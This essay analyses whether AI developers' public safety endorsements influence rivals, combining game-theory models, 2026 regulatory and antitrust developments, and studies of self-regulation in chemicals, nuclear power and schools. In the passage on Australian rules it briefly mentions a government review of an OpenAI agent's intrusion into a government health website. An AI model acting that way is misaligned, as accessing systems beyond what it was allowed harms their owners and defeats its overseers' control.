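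The White House accord of 29 September can support either suspicion. The newsletter AI Central counted 308 words in it and found no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. It judged that the signatories had agreed to less than any of them had publicly demanded, as we would expect if they wanted to deflect regulation. But the newsletter suspected regulatory capture. If the accord's terms became law, the signatories would already have the required safety teams and board committees, while smaller developers would have to build them.

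The day after the accord, news broke that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. This is only weak evidence against the view that the accord deflects regulation, because the investigation had been under way for weeks. The companies' response to a bill that made the accord's terms binding would be better evidence.

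### Aumann's objection

Suppose the sceptics are wrong about the payoffs, and Alder and Birch are in the original assurance game. Alder's endorsement was supposed to work there by making Birch think Alder was more likely to adopt. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann gave a reason to think it would not.

Even if Alder plans to skip outside testing, its payoff is higher when Birch adopts it (3 rather than 2), so Alder would endorse testing whether or not it was sincere. Birch therefore learns nothing about Alder's plans from the endorsement. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) imagine the listener thinking, "He would say that anyway."

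Suppose Birch starts out thinking that Alder is as likely to adopt as not. A sincere Alder would certainly endorse testing, and an insincere Alder would do so with probability *q*. After hearing the endorsement, Birch should put the chance that Alder will adopt at:

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1/(1 + *q*)

If an insincere Alder would always endorse, *q* is 1 and Birch's estimate stays at 0.5. Birch will adopt only if its estimate is at least two-thirds, which requires *q* to be no higher than 0.5, meaning that an insincere Alder would keep quiet at least half the time.

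In *Cheap Talk*, the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe two tests for a message. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. Alder's "we will adopt" is self-committing because, if Birch believes it and adopts, Alder gets 4 by adopting and only 3 by skipping. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Alder's message is not self-signalling, because Alder would want Birch to believe it even if Alder meant to skip. In a prisoner's dilemma, the message fails both tests, and Birch would have no reason to adopt even if it believed Alder.

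Aumann's reasoning also casts doubt on some of the other ways an endorsement is supposed to help. If Alder wants Birch to adopt testing regardless of what Alder itself does, it has a motive to tell Birch that testing is cheap, so Birch should give more weight to costs it can check than to Alder's assurances.

Farrell and Rabin take the objection seriously but suspect that talk would still help the two sides coordinate a good deal. One reason is that Alder may make its announcement before it decides what to do. If Alder has already decided to skip, it will say whatever helps it. But if it hasn't yet decided, it can expect Birch to adopt if Birch believes the announcement, and adopting then becomes Alder's own best choice. Farrell made this point in 1988, as Charness recounts in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000). Charness found, as did Clark and colleagues, that messages changed what people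 did in laboratory games, though by very different amounts.

An endorsement made while a company is still working out its plans might be more informative than a polished one made after it has privately decided what to do, but outsiders can rarely tell which they are hearing.

Competition law gives another reason to doubt that talk never influences rivals. Farrell and Rabin consider two producers, one of which proposes that both cut output to raise profits. The proposer would want its rival to cut output even if it did not intend to cut its own, so Aumann's objection applies. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, and the two economists think that experiments and common sense generally support this policy. Sacks's warning about a cartel also depends on rivals being able to influence one another by talking, since otherwise letting them talk would pose little danger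 to competition.

Birch can also respond to Alder without trusting it. If Alder publishes a good testing procedure to embarrass its competitors, Birch can still copy it. If Alder's lobbying makes a law more likely, Birch may begin hiring evaluators before it passes, even while complaining that Alder wrote the law to suit itself.

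## The view that endorsements matter only through those who can enforce them

If Birch hires evaluators because Alder's lobbying has made a law more likely, Birch is responding to the law. On the third view, most real cases are like this. Alder's endorsement has little direct effect on Birch, but anyone with power over Birch can learn from it that outside testing is feasible, what they could demand, and which companies would accept it.

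Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology came close to this view in September 2026. She told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These tools included a way to tell outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix whatever the testers find.

Before Alder endorses outside testing, a legislator who wants to make it compulsory can't easily answer a lobbyist who calls it unworkable. Afterwards she can copy Alder's procedure into a bill and call Alder's chief executive as a witness. If Birch has publicly said that Alder is right, Birch will also find the bill awkward to oppose. Praise that was easy for Birch to give may therefore be useful to an enforcer, even if Birch never meant to act on it.

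### Who can make skipping expensive

Legislatures can impose a duty on every developer at once, but they are slow. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed federal safety standards and independent audits before developers release the most dangerous models. Senators had already left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

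A country can also set conditions for doing business there. In November Australia's government said it would make frontier developers publish safety frameworks, admit independent evaluators and report incidents quickly, backed by a new regulator and "significant penalties". The same day, it released a review of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the government had not yet set a start date or decided which models the rules would cover.

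Regulators can act without a new law. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued in September that existing laws already covered dangerous products and had no exemption for AI. The shutdown of the model Fable 5 around mid-June showed that the American government could also switch off the most powerful models overnight, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. A developer that fears another shutdown has reason to prefer predictable testing rules.

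Large customers could refuse to buy any model that lacks an outside laboratory's report. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg answered the September calls for a slowdown by arguing that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. Like Rinehart's argument about competition, his argument is most convincing for faults that customers notice.

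Investors and the suppliers of chips and cloud computing could withhold what a developer needs to train its next model, but they may use that power against safety measures. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that those who fund and supply billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce returns. If Hermle and Leicht are right, Alder's endorsement could make its investors notice a cost they want removed.

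Developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, so a few resignations may matter more than a fine. Staff have this power only while they are hard to replace, and a developer that automates much of its research will need them less.

### A penalty added to the game

In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, Birch skipped outside testing no matter how confident it was that Alder would adopt it. Suppose an enforcer has a 30% chance of catching and punishing a company that skips, and the punishment lowers the company's payoff by 5. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is subtracted from both payoffs from skipping.

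| | Birch adopts | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder adopts | 4 each | Alder 0, Birch 3.5 |
| Alder skips | Alder 3.5, Birch 0 | 0.5 each |

With *p* again as the probability Birch gives to Alder adopting:

Adopting: 4*p*

Skipping: 3.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 3*p*

Adopting is at least as good as skipping when *p* ≥ 1/2. The companies are back in an assurance game, and Alder's statements can affect Birch's choice again. If Alder's statements raise Birch's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, adopting goes from slightly worse than skipping (1.6 against 1.7) to slightly better (2.4 against 2.3).

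For any expected penalty *e*, Birch adopts when *p* ≥ 2 − *e*. If *e* is below 1, even certainty about Alder isn't enough. If *e* is above 2, Birch should adopt regardless of what it expects of Alder. Reassurance from Alder can therefore change Birch's decision only when *e* is between 1 and 2. If the punishment is 5, the chance of punishment must be between 20% and 40%.

An endorsement can also change *e*, which is the effect that matters most on the third view. Suppose the chance of punishment starts at 15%, so that *e* is 0.75 and Birch skips. Alder then helps persuade a legislature to create an inspectorate, which raises the chance to 45%. Now *e* is 2.25, so Birch adopts, although it has learned nothing about Alder's own plans.

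The penalty only partly answers Aumann's objection. If Birch believes Alder's promise and adopts, Alder now does better by keeping the promise (4 against 3.5). But even if Alder intended to skip, it would still want Birch to adopt, because it would then get 3.5 instead of 0.5. Birch still learns more from what the enforcer does than from Alder's promise.

### Penalties only for those who promised

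An enforcer could instead punish only the companies that promise to be safe and then break that promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this arrangement mathematically.

Two developers race for a large prize, such as control of a market. Safe work costs money and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work is free and proceeds at a higher speed, *s*. The first to finish takes the prize, and they share it if they tie. But a developer that wins with unsafe work loses everything with probability *r*.

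The table gives a developer's expected gain per step when *s* is 1.5 and *r* is 60%, ignoring the small costs and income along the way. A gain of 1 equals the whole prize divided by the number of steps in the race.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The 0.6 is a 40% chance of keeping the prize multiplied by the speed of 1.5. This is another prisoner's dilemma.

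When *r* is below 1 − 1/*s*, or 33% here, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones. When *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78%, developers in the model end up safe without any help. Their own interests lead them to an outcome that is worse for both only when *r* is between those values.

Han and colleagues then let the developers make a safety pact before the race, which takes effect only if both agree. They compared five strategies:

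| Strategy | Willing to make the pact? | Conduct in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Safe if the rival also agrees, otherwise unsafe; punishes a rival that cheats |
| Non-punishing partner | Yes | Safe if the rival also agrees, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Independent safe developer | No | Always safe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |

Punishment slows down both the cheat and the punisher. In a second version of the model, an outside institution punishes cheats, so there is no punisher strategy.

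The researchers calculated how common each strategy would become among 100 developers that tended to copy whoever was doing best. Open risk-takers were most common when *r* was low, and independent safe developers when it was high. Punishers were most common in the lower part of the middle range, where safe development most needed support. They did well because they were cautious only with rivals that had also agreed to be cautious, so open risk-takers could not exploit them.

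The pact worked less well when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, and some cheats then survived. Halving the institution's penalty also weakened the improvement in the middle range. Every version of the pact came with punishment for cheats, so the model provides no evidence that unenforced promises work.

Han and colleagues prefer this arrangement to punishing all unsafe work, which in their model also deters risk-taking that leaves both developers better off. But the model counts only the developers' gains. In it, the unsafe winner of the race loses its prize in a disaster and nobody else is harmed, whereas the public would bear most of the harm from an engineered pathogen. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for penalizing unsafe work by any developer, including those that never promised anything.

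### How promises became legal duties

Several safety practices that began as voluntary promises are now legal duties. In 2023 the White House got seven developers in July and eight more companies in September to commit to, among other things, internal and external testing before release (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023). At a summit in Seoul the next year, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would maintain safety frameworks and follow them.

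California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require frontier developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on companies that sign it. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks developers' safety policies, argues that legislators had to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed. This history fits the third view because the companies' voluntary frameworks gave legislators something to make compulsory.

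Developers disagreed about these measures. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said the bill would make every company spell out how it assesses and reduces risks. Meta refused to sign the European code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security.

Some companies became more supportive of regulation in 2026. In September, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal to require frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei had described the company as firmly against California's SB 1047 two years earlier. In June, Elon Musk responded to the push for an AI regulator by suggesting the name "AIAIAI", pronounced "ay yai yai". In July, he called a proposal for a testing body "a thoughtful framework overall", TechCentral reported.

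The penalties are still small. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares this with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion and Anthropic's annual revenue, which was then approaching $20 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would bring in $1 million in about half an hour. Even if a fine of that size were certain, it would hardly change the payoffs in the game, though a company publicly found to have broken the law might also lose customers or staff.

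Penalties can also lead companies to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the compliance document much thinner and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. A cautious lawyer would probably advise any developer to promise less, since the company writes the document and can be fined for breaking it.

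Gallagher concludes that the law needs minimum standards that companies don't write themselves. Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, has said that SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define best practice. That is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but it isn't a reason to let developers also judge their own compliance.

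### Asking the government for a brake

In the July 2026 petition, an open letter, employees asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of slowing down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,224 by the time Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about the letter, which he strongly supported. He reproduced an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were more willing to sign than employees overall.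 Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The letter showed the government who would accept a mechanism for slowing down, which matters on the third view. It is weaker evidence that staff can act as enforcers, because the signatories demanded nothing of their employers and threatened no consequences. The two companies could therefore endorse the letter without changing anything. Nearly a quarter of the people on the 28 July list signed anonymously, perhaps because they doubted how much their numbers protected them.

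### A standards body without a government

Two weeks earlier Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, had proposed an enforcer, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is funded by the industry and polices American brokerage firms under government oversight. Independent experts would hold most of the seats on the new body's board. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and could slow the whole industry if necessary, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*.

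Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Amodei agreed with its direction but preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

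By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing an AI standards body. Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report that Hassabis's essay prompted the talks, which began before that month's alarm about AI safety. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). These talks are better evidence of influence between developers than rivals' posts praising the idea.

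The companies did not get the government backing they wanted. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first. Both opponents signed the White House's voluntary accord in September, so they may have objected more to having a regulator than to the practices.

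In late September the three developers planned to go ahead, without government oversight, with a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but that nobody had defined its enforcement powers. By early December there was no confirmed launch.

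FINRA's members can't ignore it, because the government backs it. A body that three competitors create and fund would need another source of power. It could expel a member that failed its tests, but expulsion would hurt the member only if customers, insurers or regulators cared about membership. The plan also leaves Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, so the companies most likely to undercut the members might face no tests.

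### What rivals may agree on

Developers could in principle enforce a slowdown themselves by agreeing on its terms and punishing whoever broke them, but American competition law makes this legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could treat a pact to slow development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. A research-cooperation statute offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

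Much safety cooperation carries less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists reports of incidents, model weaknesses and defence methods among the examples closest to lawful sharing of cybersecurity information. Discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of development comes closer to illegal coordination between competitors. Alder and Birch could probably share a test for dangerous biological knowledge, but they would run a greater risk by agreeing that neither would release a model before March.

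Officials have offered developers advice but no exemption from antitrust law. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any leading developer with a concern would get a meeting. In July the division also reopened a programme that lets companies ask in advance whether it would challenge their plans. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had issued under the programme in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*), so a developer could reasonably wonder how long its own letter would last.

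Private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what officials say. On 18 September, four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They rely on public statements and press reports, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". According to Stan (2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the response to it as acceptance. They want triple damages and a court order.

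The lawsuit may fail, since parallel public statements don't necessarily amount to an agreement. But it still makes endorsements riskier, especially the kind that would help most in an assurance game. Alder can safely say that it will test its own models for longer. Saying that it will do so if Birch does too would reassure Birch more, but it would also give a plaintiff better evidence of an agreement.

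Competition law can also punish rivals for agreeing to be less careful. European carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts paid about $1 billion in fines after agreeing not to do better than the law required, according to Clubic. AI developers that settled on a common safety standard could face similar penalties if they also agreed not to exceed it.

All this pushes developers to seek government action. The plaintiffs stress that no agency compelled the companies to slow down and that Congress has granted no exemption. A law that set the pace for all developers would largely remove the need for competitors to agree on one.

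### Where the three views part

The three views give different answers to four questions about what developers do.

| Question | Rivals follow a good example | Competition defeats good intentions | Enforcers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a rival carry out a costly practice that nobody can require? | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| When will its conduct change? | After a competitor shows that the practice works | When the practice starts to pay | When a penalty becomes likely |
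| Which companies will change? | Those competing for the same staff and customers | Those that can change cheaply | Those the enforcer can reach, including opponents |
| What happens if the pressure stops? | Much of the practice survives | Companies drop whatever costs them sales | Companies drop whatever the penalty was holding in place |

A sceptic and a believer in enforcers would both expect a rival to ignore an unenforced norm, so seeing this happen wouldn't show which of them is right. They disagree more about the effect of a serious penalty. The sceptic would expect large companies to shape the rule to suit themselves or comply only on paper, while the believer in enforcers would expect real changes in testing and release.

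A purely voluntary norm is a better test of whether rivals follow a good example. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III presented a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace to executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The executives had helped write the principles, which are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). If one of these companies tested its models more thoroughly as a result, that would be evidence against both other views. But under one principle, developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", and an outsider would find it hard to show that a company had failed to do so.

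## What experiments and studies of other industries have measured

The AI industry has no company that faced the same incidents and laws as a developer's rivals but never heard that developer's safety endorsement, so researchers have no comparison for how the rivals responded. Economists have looked for comparison companies in industries with thousands of firms, and psychologists have created comparison groups by assigning people at random. AI developers differ from all the people and companies in these studies, most obviously because there are so few of them.

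### Shareholder votes that could have gone either way

Shareholders of an American company can propose, for example, that it pollute less or recruit a more diverse workforce, and vote on the proposal at the annual meeting. In *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Cao, Liang and Zhan studied what competitors did in the year after such votes.

Comparing the competitors of all companies that passed such proposals with those of all companies that rejected them would be misleading. If 80% of Alder's shareholders want it to cut emissions, Alder probably works in an industry where customers and regulators want the same from every company, and Birch might have cut its emissions anyway. Close votes allow a better comparison. If 50.1% of shareholders support the proposal at Alder and 49.9% support a similar one at another company, Fir, a single fund manager could have reversed either result.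 Because the difference between the two results is almost entirely luck, Fir's competitors should resemble Alder's, and researchers can use them to estimate what Birch would have done if Alder's proposal had failed. Economists call this comparison of narrow wins and narrow losses a regression discontinuity design.

In May 2010, for example, a proposal on carbon dioxide failed at Massey Energy with 45.6% of the vote, and two days later one on greenhouse gases passed at IDACORP with 51.2%. One such pair is not enough to draw a conclusion, because a coal company's competitors differ from an electricity company's, but those differences should roughly cancel out over many pairs.

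Very few votes are close enough to be decided by luck alone, so the researchers also used votes further from 50% and fitted a line through them:

*Y* = *α* + *βX* + *ρ* · *Pass* + *ε*

*Y* is a competitor's social responsibility score in the year after the vote. *X* is the share of votes in favour, measured from 50%, and *Pass* is 1 if the proposal passed and 0 if it failed. The term *βX* accounts for any gradual change in scores with the vote share, such as better scores in industries where shareholders are more supportive, and *ε* covers everything else that affects a score. The estimated effect of the vote is *ρ*, the jump in competitors' scores at 50%.

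The scores came from KLD, a ratings firm that gives a company a point for each good deed, such as a recycling programme, and takes one away for each harm. The researchers rescaled the points for community relations, diversity, employees and the environment, then added them up, so the total could run from −4 to 4. Their data covered 1,407 votes from 1997 to 2011 and 3,452 competitors. They identified the competitors by comparing companies' descriptions of their products in annual filings.

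Competitors scored 0.16 higher when the vote narrowly passed than when it narrowly failed. If KLD recognised six good deeds in a category, each would raise the score by about 0.17, so the typical competitor seems to have added roughly one initiative. There was no significant effect among similar companies that did not compete with the voting company.

"Narrow" is a generous description, though. The main estimate used votes within 15.6 percentage points of 50%, and there were only 135 of them. Changing the width of the band changed the answer somewhat:

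| Votes included | Observations of competitors | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 42% to 58% | 1,884 | 0.10 |
| 38% to 62% | 3,900 | 0.16 |
| 34% to 66% | 5,507 | 0.16 |
| 27% to 73% | 12,385 | 0.12 |

All four estimates are positive and statistically significant, but they depend on few successful votes because shareholders rarely pass these proposals. Only 945 of the study's 38,630 observations followed a successful vote. The company holding each vote had about 27 competitors on average, so those observations probably came from around 35 votes. A few unusual companies could therefore have changed the estimates substantially.

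The competitors improved by adding good deeds, but their harms did not measurably fall. In Birch's case, that would mean starting a recycling scheme while spilling as much waste as before. Competitors also tended to copy the kind of practice that had been voted on. After votes on the environment, only their environmental scores rose significantly, and after votes on the treatment of employees, only their employee scores did. An AI developer that responded this way to a rival's endorsement of outside testing might publish a testing policy but release as many dangerous models as before.

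Shareholder votes of this kind don't bind the company, so the study also offers some evidence on the difference between a promise and a practice. When the company carried out a proposal that had passed, its competitors' scores rose by 0.17. When it did nothing, the rise was 0.07 smaller. Competitors apparently responded to the vote alone, but they responded more when action followed. This comparison is weaker than the main one because luck decided the closest votes but not which companies then acted on them. The researchers also had trouble telling which companies had acted, and their estimates of the effect of carrying out a proposal ran from 0.18 to 0.95, depending on the evidence they accepted.

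Competition did not prevent copying, which appeared mainly among companies that sold similar products and so had the most reason to worry about one another. A sceptic would reply that one extra initiative is a small commitment, and that no company in the study had to hold back a product while a rival launched one.

Cao and colleagues changed their explanation of why competitors copied. Competitors' shares did 0.58% worse in the three days around a successful vote than around a failed one. In the working version of the study, the researchers took this as a sign of herding, meaning that companies copied without working out whether it would benefit them. In the published version (2019), they described the copying as a strategic response to a competitive threat, partly because share prices fell significantly at competitors that would find it harder to catch up. That is closer to Amodei's account,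 in which rivals worry about looking less responsible.

Birch's directors may also have seen Alder's vote as a warning that their own shareholders would soon ask for the same thing, which is compatible with both other explanations. If so, they were responding to people who could enforce the demand. The votes came from shareholders who wanted managers to do something they might not have chosen to do. Amodei's essay came from a chief executive describing his own plans, so a rival could reasonably treat it differently.

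### A promise by the chemical industry

Chemical makers did choose their own promise, in circumstances similar to those of AI developers. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. By 1990, 58% of Americans viewed the industry unfavourably, up from 40% a decade earlier. Most did not distinguish one company from another, so each company had a stake in how the others behaved. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

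The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for instance, but each decided by how much. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress every year, nobody outside the company had to check, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

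King and Lenox examined pollution between 1987 and 1996 at 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. American plants had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, and the researchers weighted 246 of these chemicals by how dangerous they were, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's pollution with the amount they would expect for its size and line of business.

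Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster than non-members. The fall in members' pollution after they made their promise is therefore not evidence that the promise caused it. In some tests members improved more slowly, although this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company with its own record. Members had also started dirtier than comparable companies, perhaps because polluters had the most to gain from appearing responsible.

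The non-members' record is more relevant to AI because they were rivals who had promised nothing. Once the programme began, their annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care might have helped by drawing the attention of campaigners and other outsiders to companies that had not joined. If they are right, an endorsement can change rivals' conduct by leading outsiders to put pressure on them, even when the endorsers do little to act on it themselves.

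The evidence for this effect is thin because the researchers compared the industry before and after 1990 but did not compare it with a similar industry that had no such programme. A new regulation or a cheaper way of cleaning up might explain why non-members improved faster, but either explanation would also have to account for why members did not.

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so the effect of membership is hard to isolate. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to solve this with instrumental variables, which are facts that make a company more likely to join without otherwise affecting its pollution. One was whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. Using records from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution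 by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of progress.

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. With a different method, which matched members to similar non-members, the figure was only 0.66. The smaller estimate is easier to believe because the first method also implies, oddly, a bigger fall in accidents of the kinds the codes covered (5.75 per 100 plants) than in accidents of all kinds.

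Even the smaller estimate suggests that a voluntary programme without outside checks can do some good. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people, so members had a stronger self-interested reason to follow the advice on accidents. AI developers may likewise do less to prevent dangers that mainly affect other people.

### When outsiders began to check

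King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation might need penalties from "informed outsiders". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cited a federal government report that credited their research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. From 2005 the programme required every member to obtain third-party certification.

In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with non-members before and after the new rule, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) applied difference-in-differences to 1,136 plants and found no significant change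 in the likelihood or severity of accidents.

These results concern the average plant and don't rule out a small benefit, but they give some reason to doubt that the presence of outside evaluators is enough to change AI developers. A certifier who checks a company against a management code can confirm that it has a waste-reduction programme without checking whether the company produces less waste. Similarly, a laboratory could certify that Birch has a testing department and a risk committee while Birch goes on releasing the same models.

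The American nuclear industry's own programme achieved more, according to work by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox discuss. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected members' plants and could turn to the government's nuclear regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute passed its findings to the regulator twice, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown.

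The nuclear industry's record supports the view that enforcement determines how companies behave. With few companies, the industry resembled frontier AI more than the chemical industry did, but regulation limited competition between them. An operator whose reactor stood idle for a month was therefore less likely to lose customers permanently to a rival. AI developers would have to satisfy inspectors while also competing for customers.

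### Messages before a game

Field studies like these can't show whether Alder's promise changed what Birch expected Alder to do, which is how endorsements were supposed to work in the assurance game. Experiments can come closer to showing this, because experimenters set the payoffs and decide who may speak.

In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) had pairs of players make choices after one or both had sent a non-binding message. One of the two kinds of game in the experiment resembled the assurance game, in that one choice was less risky than the other. (Skipping testing is the less risky choice for Birch, which gets at least 2 if it skips and may get 0 if it adopts.) In that game, pairs always reached the outcome that was better for both players when both sent messages, but not always when only one did.

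In the assurance game, a reply might matter because Alder cannot see whether its promise has made Birch confident enough to adopt. If Alder thinks there is only a 60% chance that Birch will adopt, it expects 2.4 from adopting and 2.6 from skipping, so it skips and breaks a promise it made sincerely. If Birch replies that it will adopt too, and this raises Alder's estimate above two-thirds, both companies adopt.

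Altman's reply to Amodei may therefore have been useful, even though writing it required no sacrifice from OpenAI, because it gave Anthropic reason to think it might not be alone.

Replies did not help in every game. In the experiment's other type of game, which included a cooperative strategy, a message from one player made the best outcome more common, but messages from both did not always reduce coordination failures. One-way messages also worked well in a laboratory test of Aumann's objection, at least when players sent the message before choosing an action. So an endorsement's effect depends on details of the game that are hard to observe among real companies.

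Players in laboratory experiments know the payoffs and have only one partner. Birch has to guess what Alder stands to gain from cheating, has several other rivals, and knows that Alder's promise was partly meant for senators and investors. The experiments support the claim that cheap talk can help people reach a better outcome when they already prefer it. They can't show whether AI developers do prefer it, which is the main disagreement between Amodei and the sceptics.

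### Pupils chosen by lottery

In the 2012–13 school year, Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow tested public endorsements on 24,191 pupils in 56 New Jersey schools. According to Princeton University's *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016), the state had recently passed a law requiring anti-bullying training for teachers without funding it, which gave the researchers an opening to offer schools their own programme. The schools volunteered, and the researchers randomly chose half to receive the programme. The law applied to both halves, so it could not explain a difference between them.

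In each chosen school, the researchers then randomly selected 20 to 32 pupils and encouraged them to take a public stand against conflict. They had already mapped who paid attention to whom in every school, so they could see whose example mattered most. Some pupils, whom they called "social referents", had an unusually strong influence on how others behaved.

The announcement's figure of 30% for the fall in schools' reports of conflict is too high. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow revised the estimate to 25% in *Correction* (2018). They had calculated the 30% by dividing two rounded numbers, only one of which they had adjusted for differences between the schools. They also noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a difference of this size could fairly easily have arisen by chance.

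If some pupils influence their peers more than others do, some developers may too, and an endorsement from the company that rivals watch most closely would have more effect than one from a company that few watch. But the comparison is loose, because a programme encouraged at least 20 pupils in each school, whereas Amodei is one person who published an essay. A pupil who stops picking fights also gives up much less than a company that delays a model.

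The researchers also chose the pupils by lottery, so they could separate the effect of the pupils' example from whatever makes a person want to set one. AI developers endorse a practice when it suits them, often when their rivals are also starting to favor it, so it is harder to tell whether the endorsement changed what rivals did.

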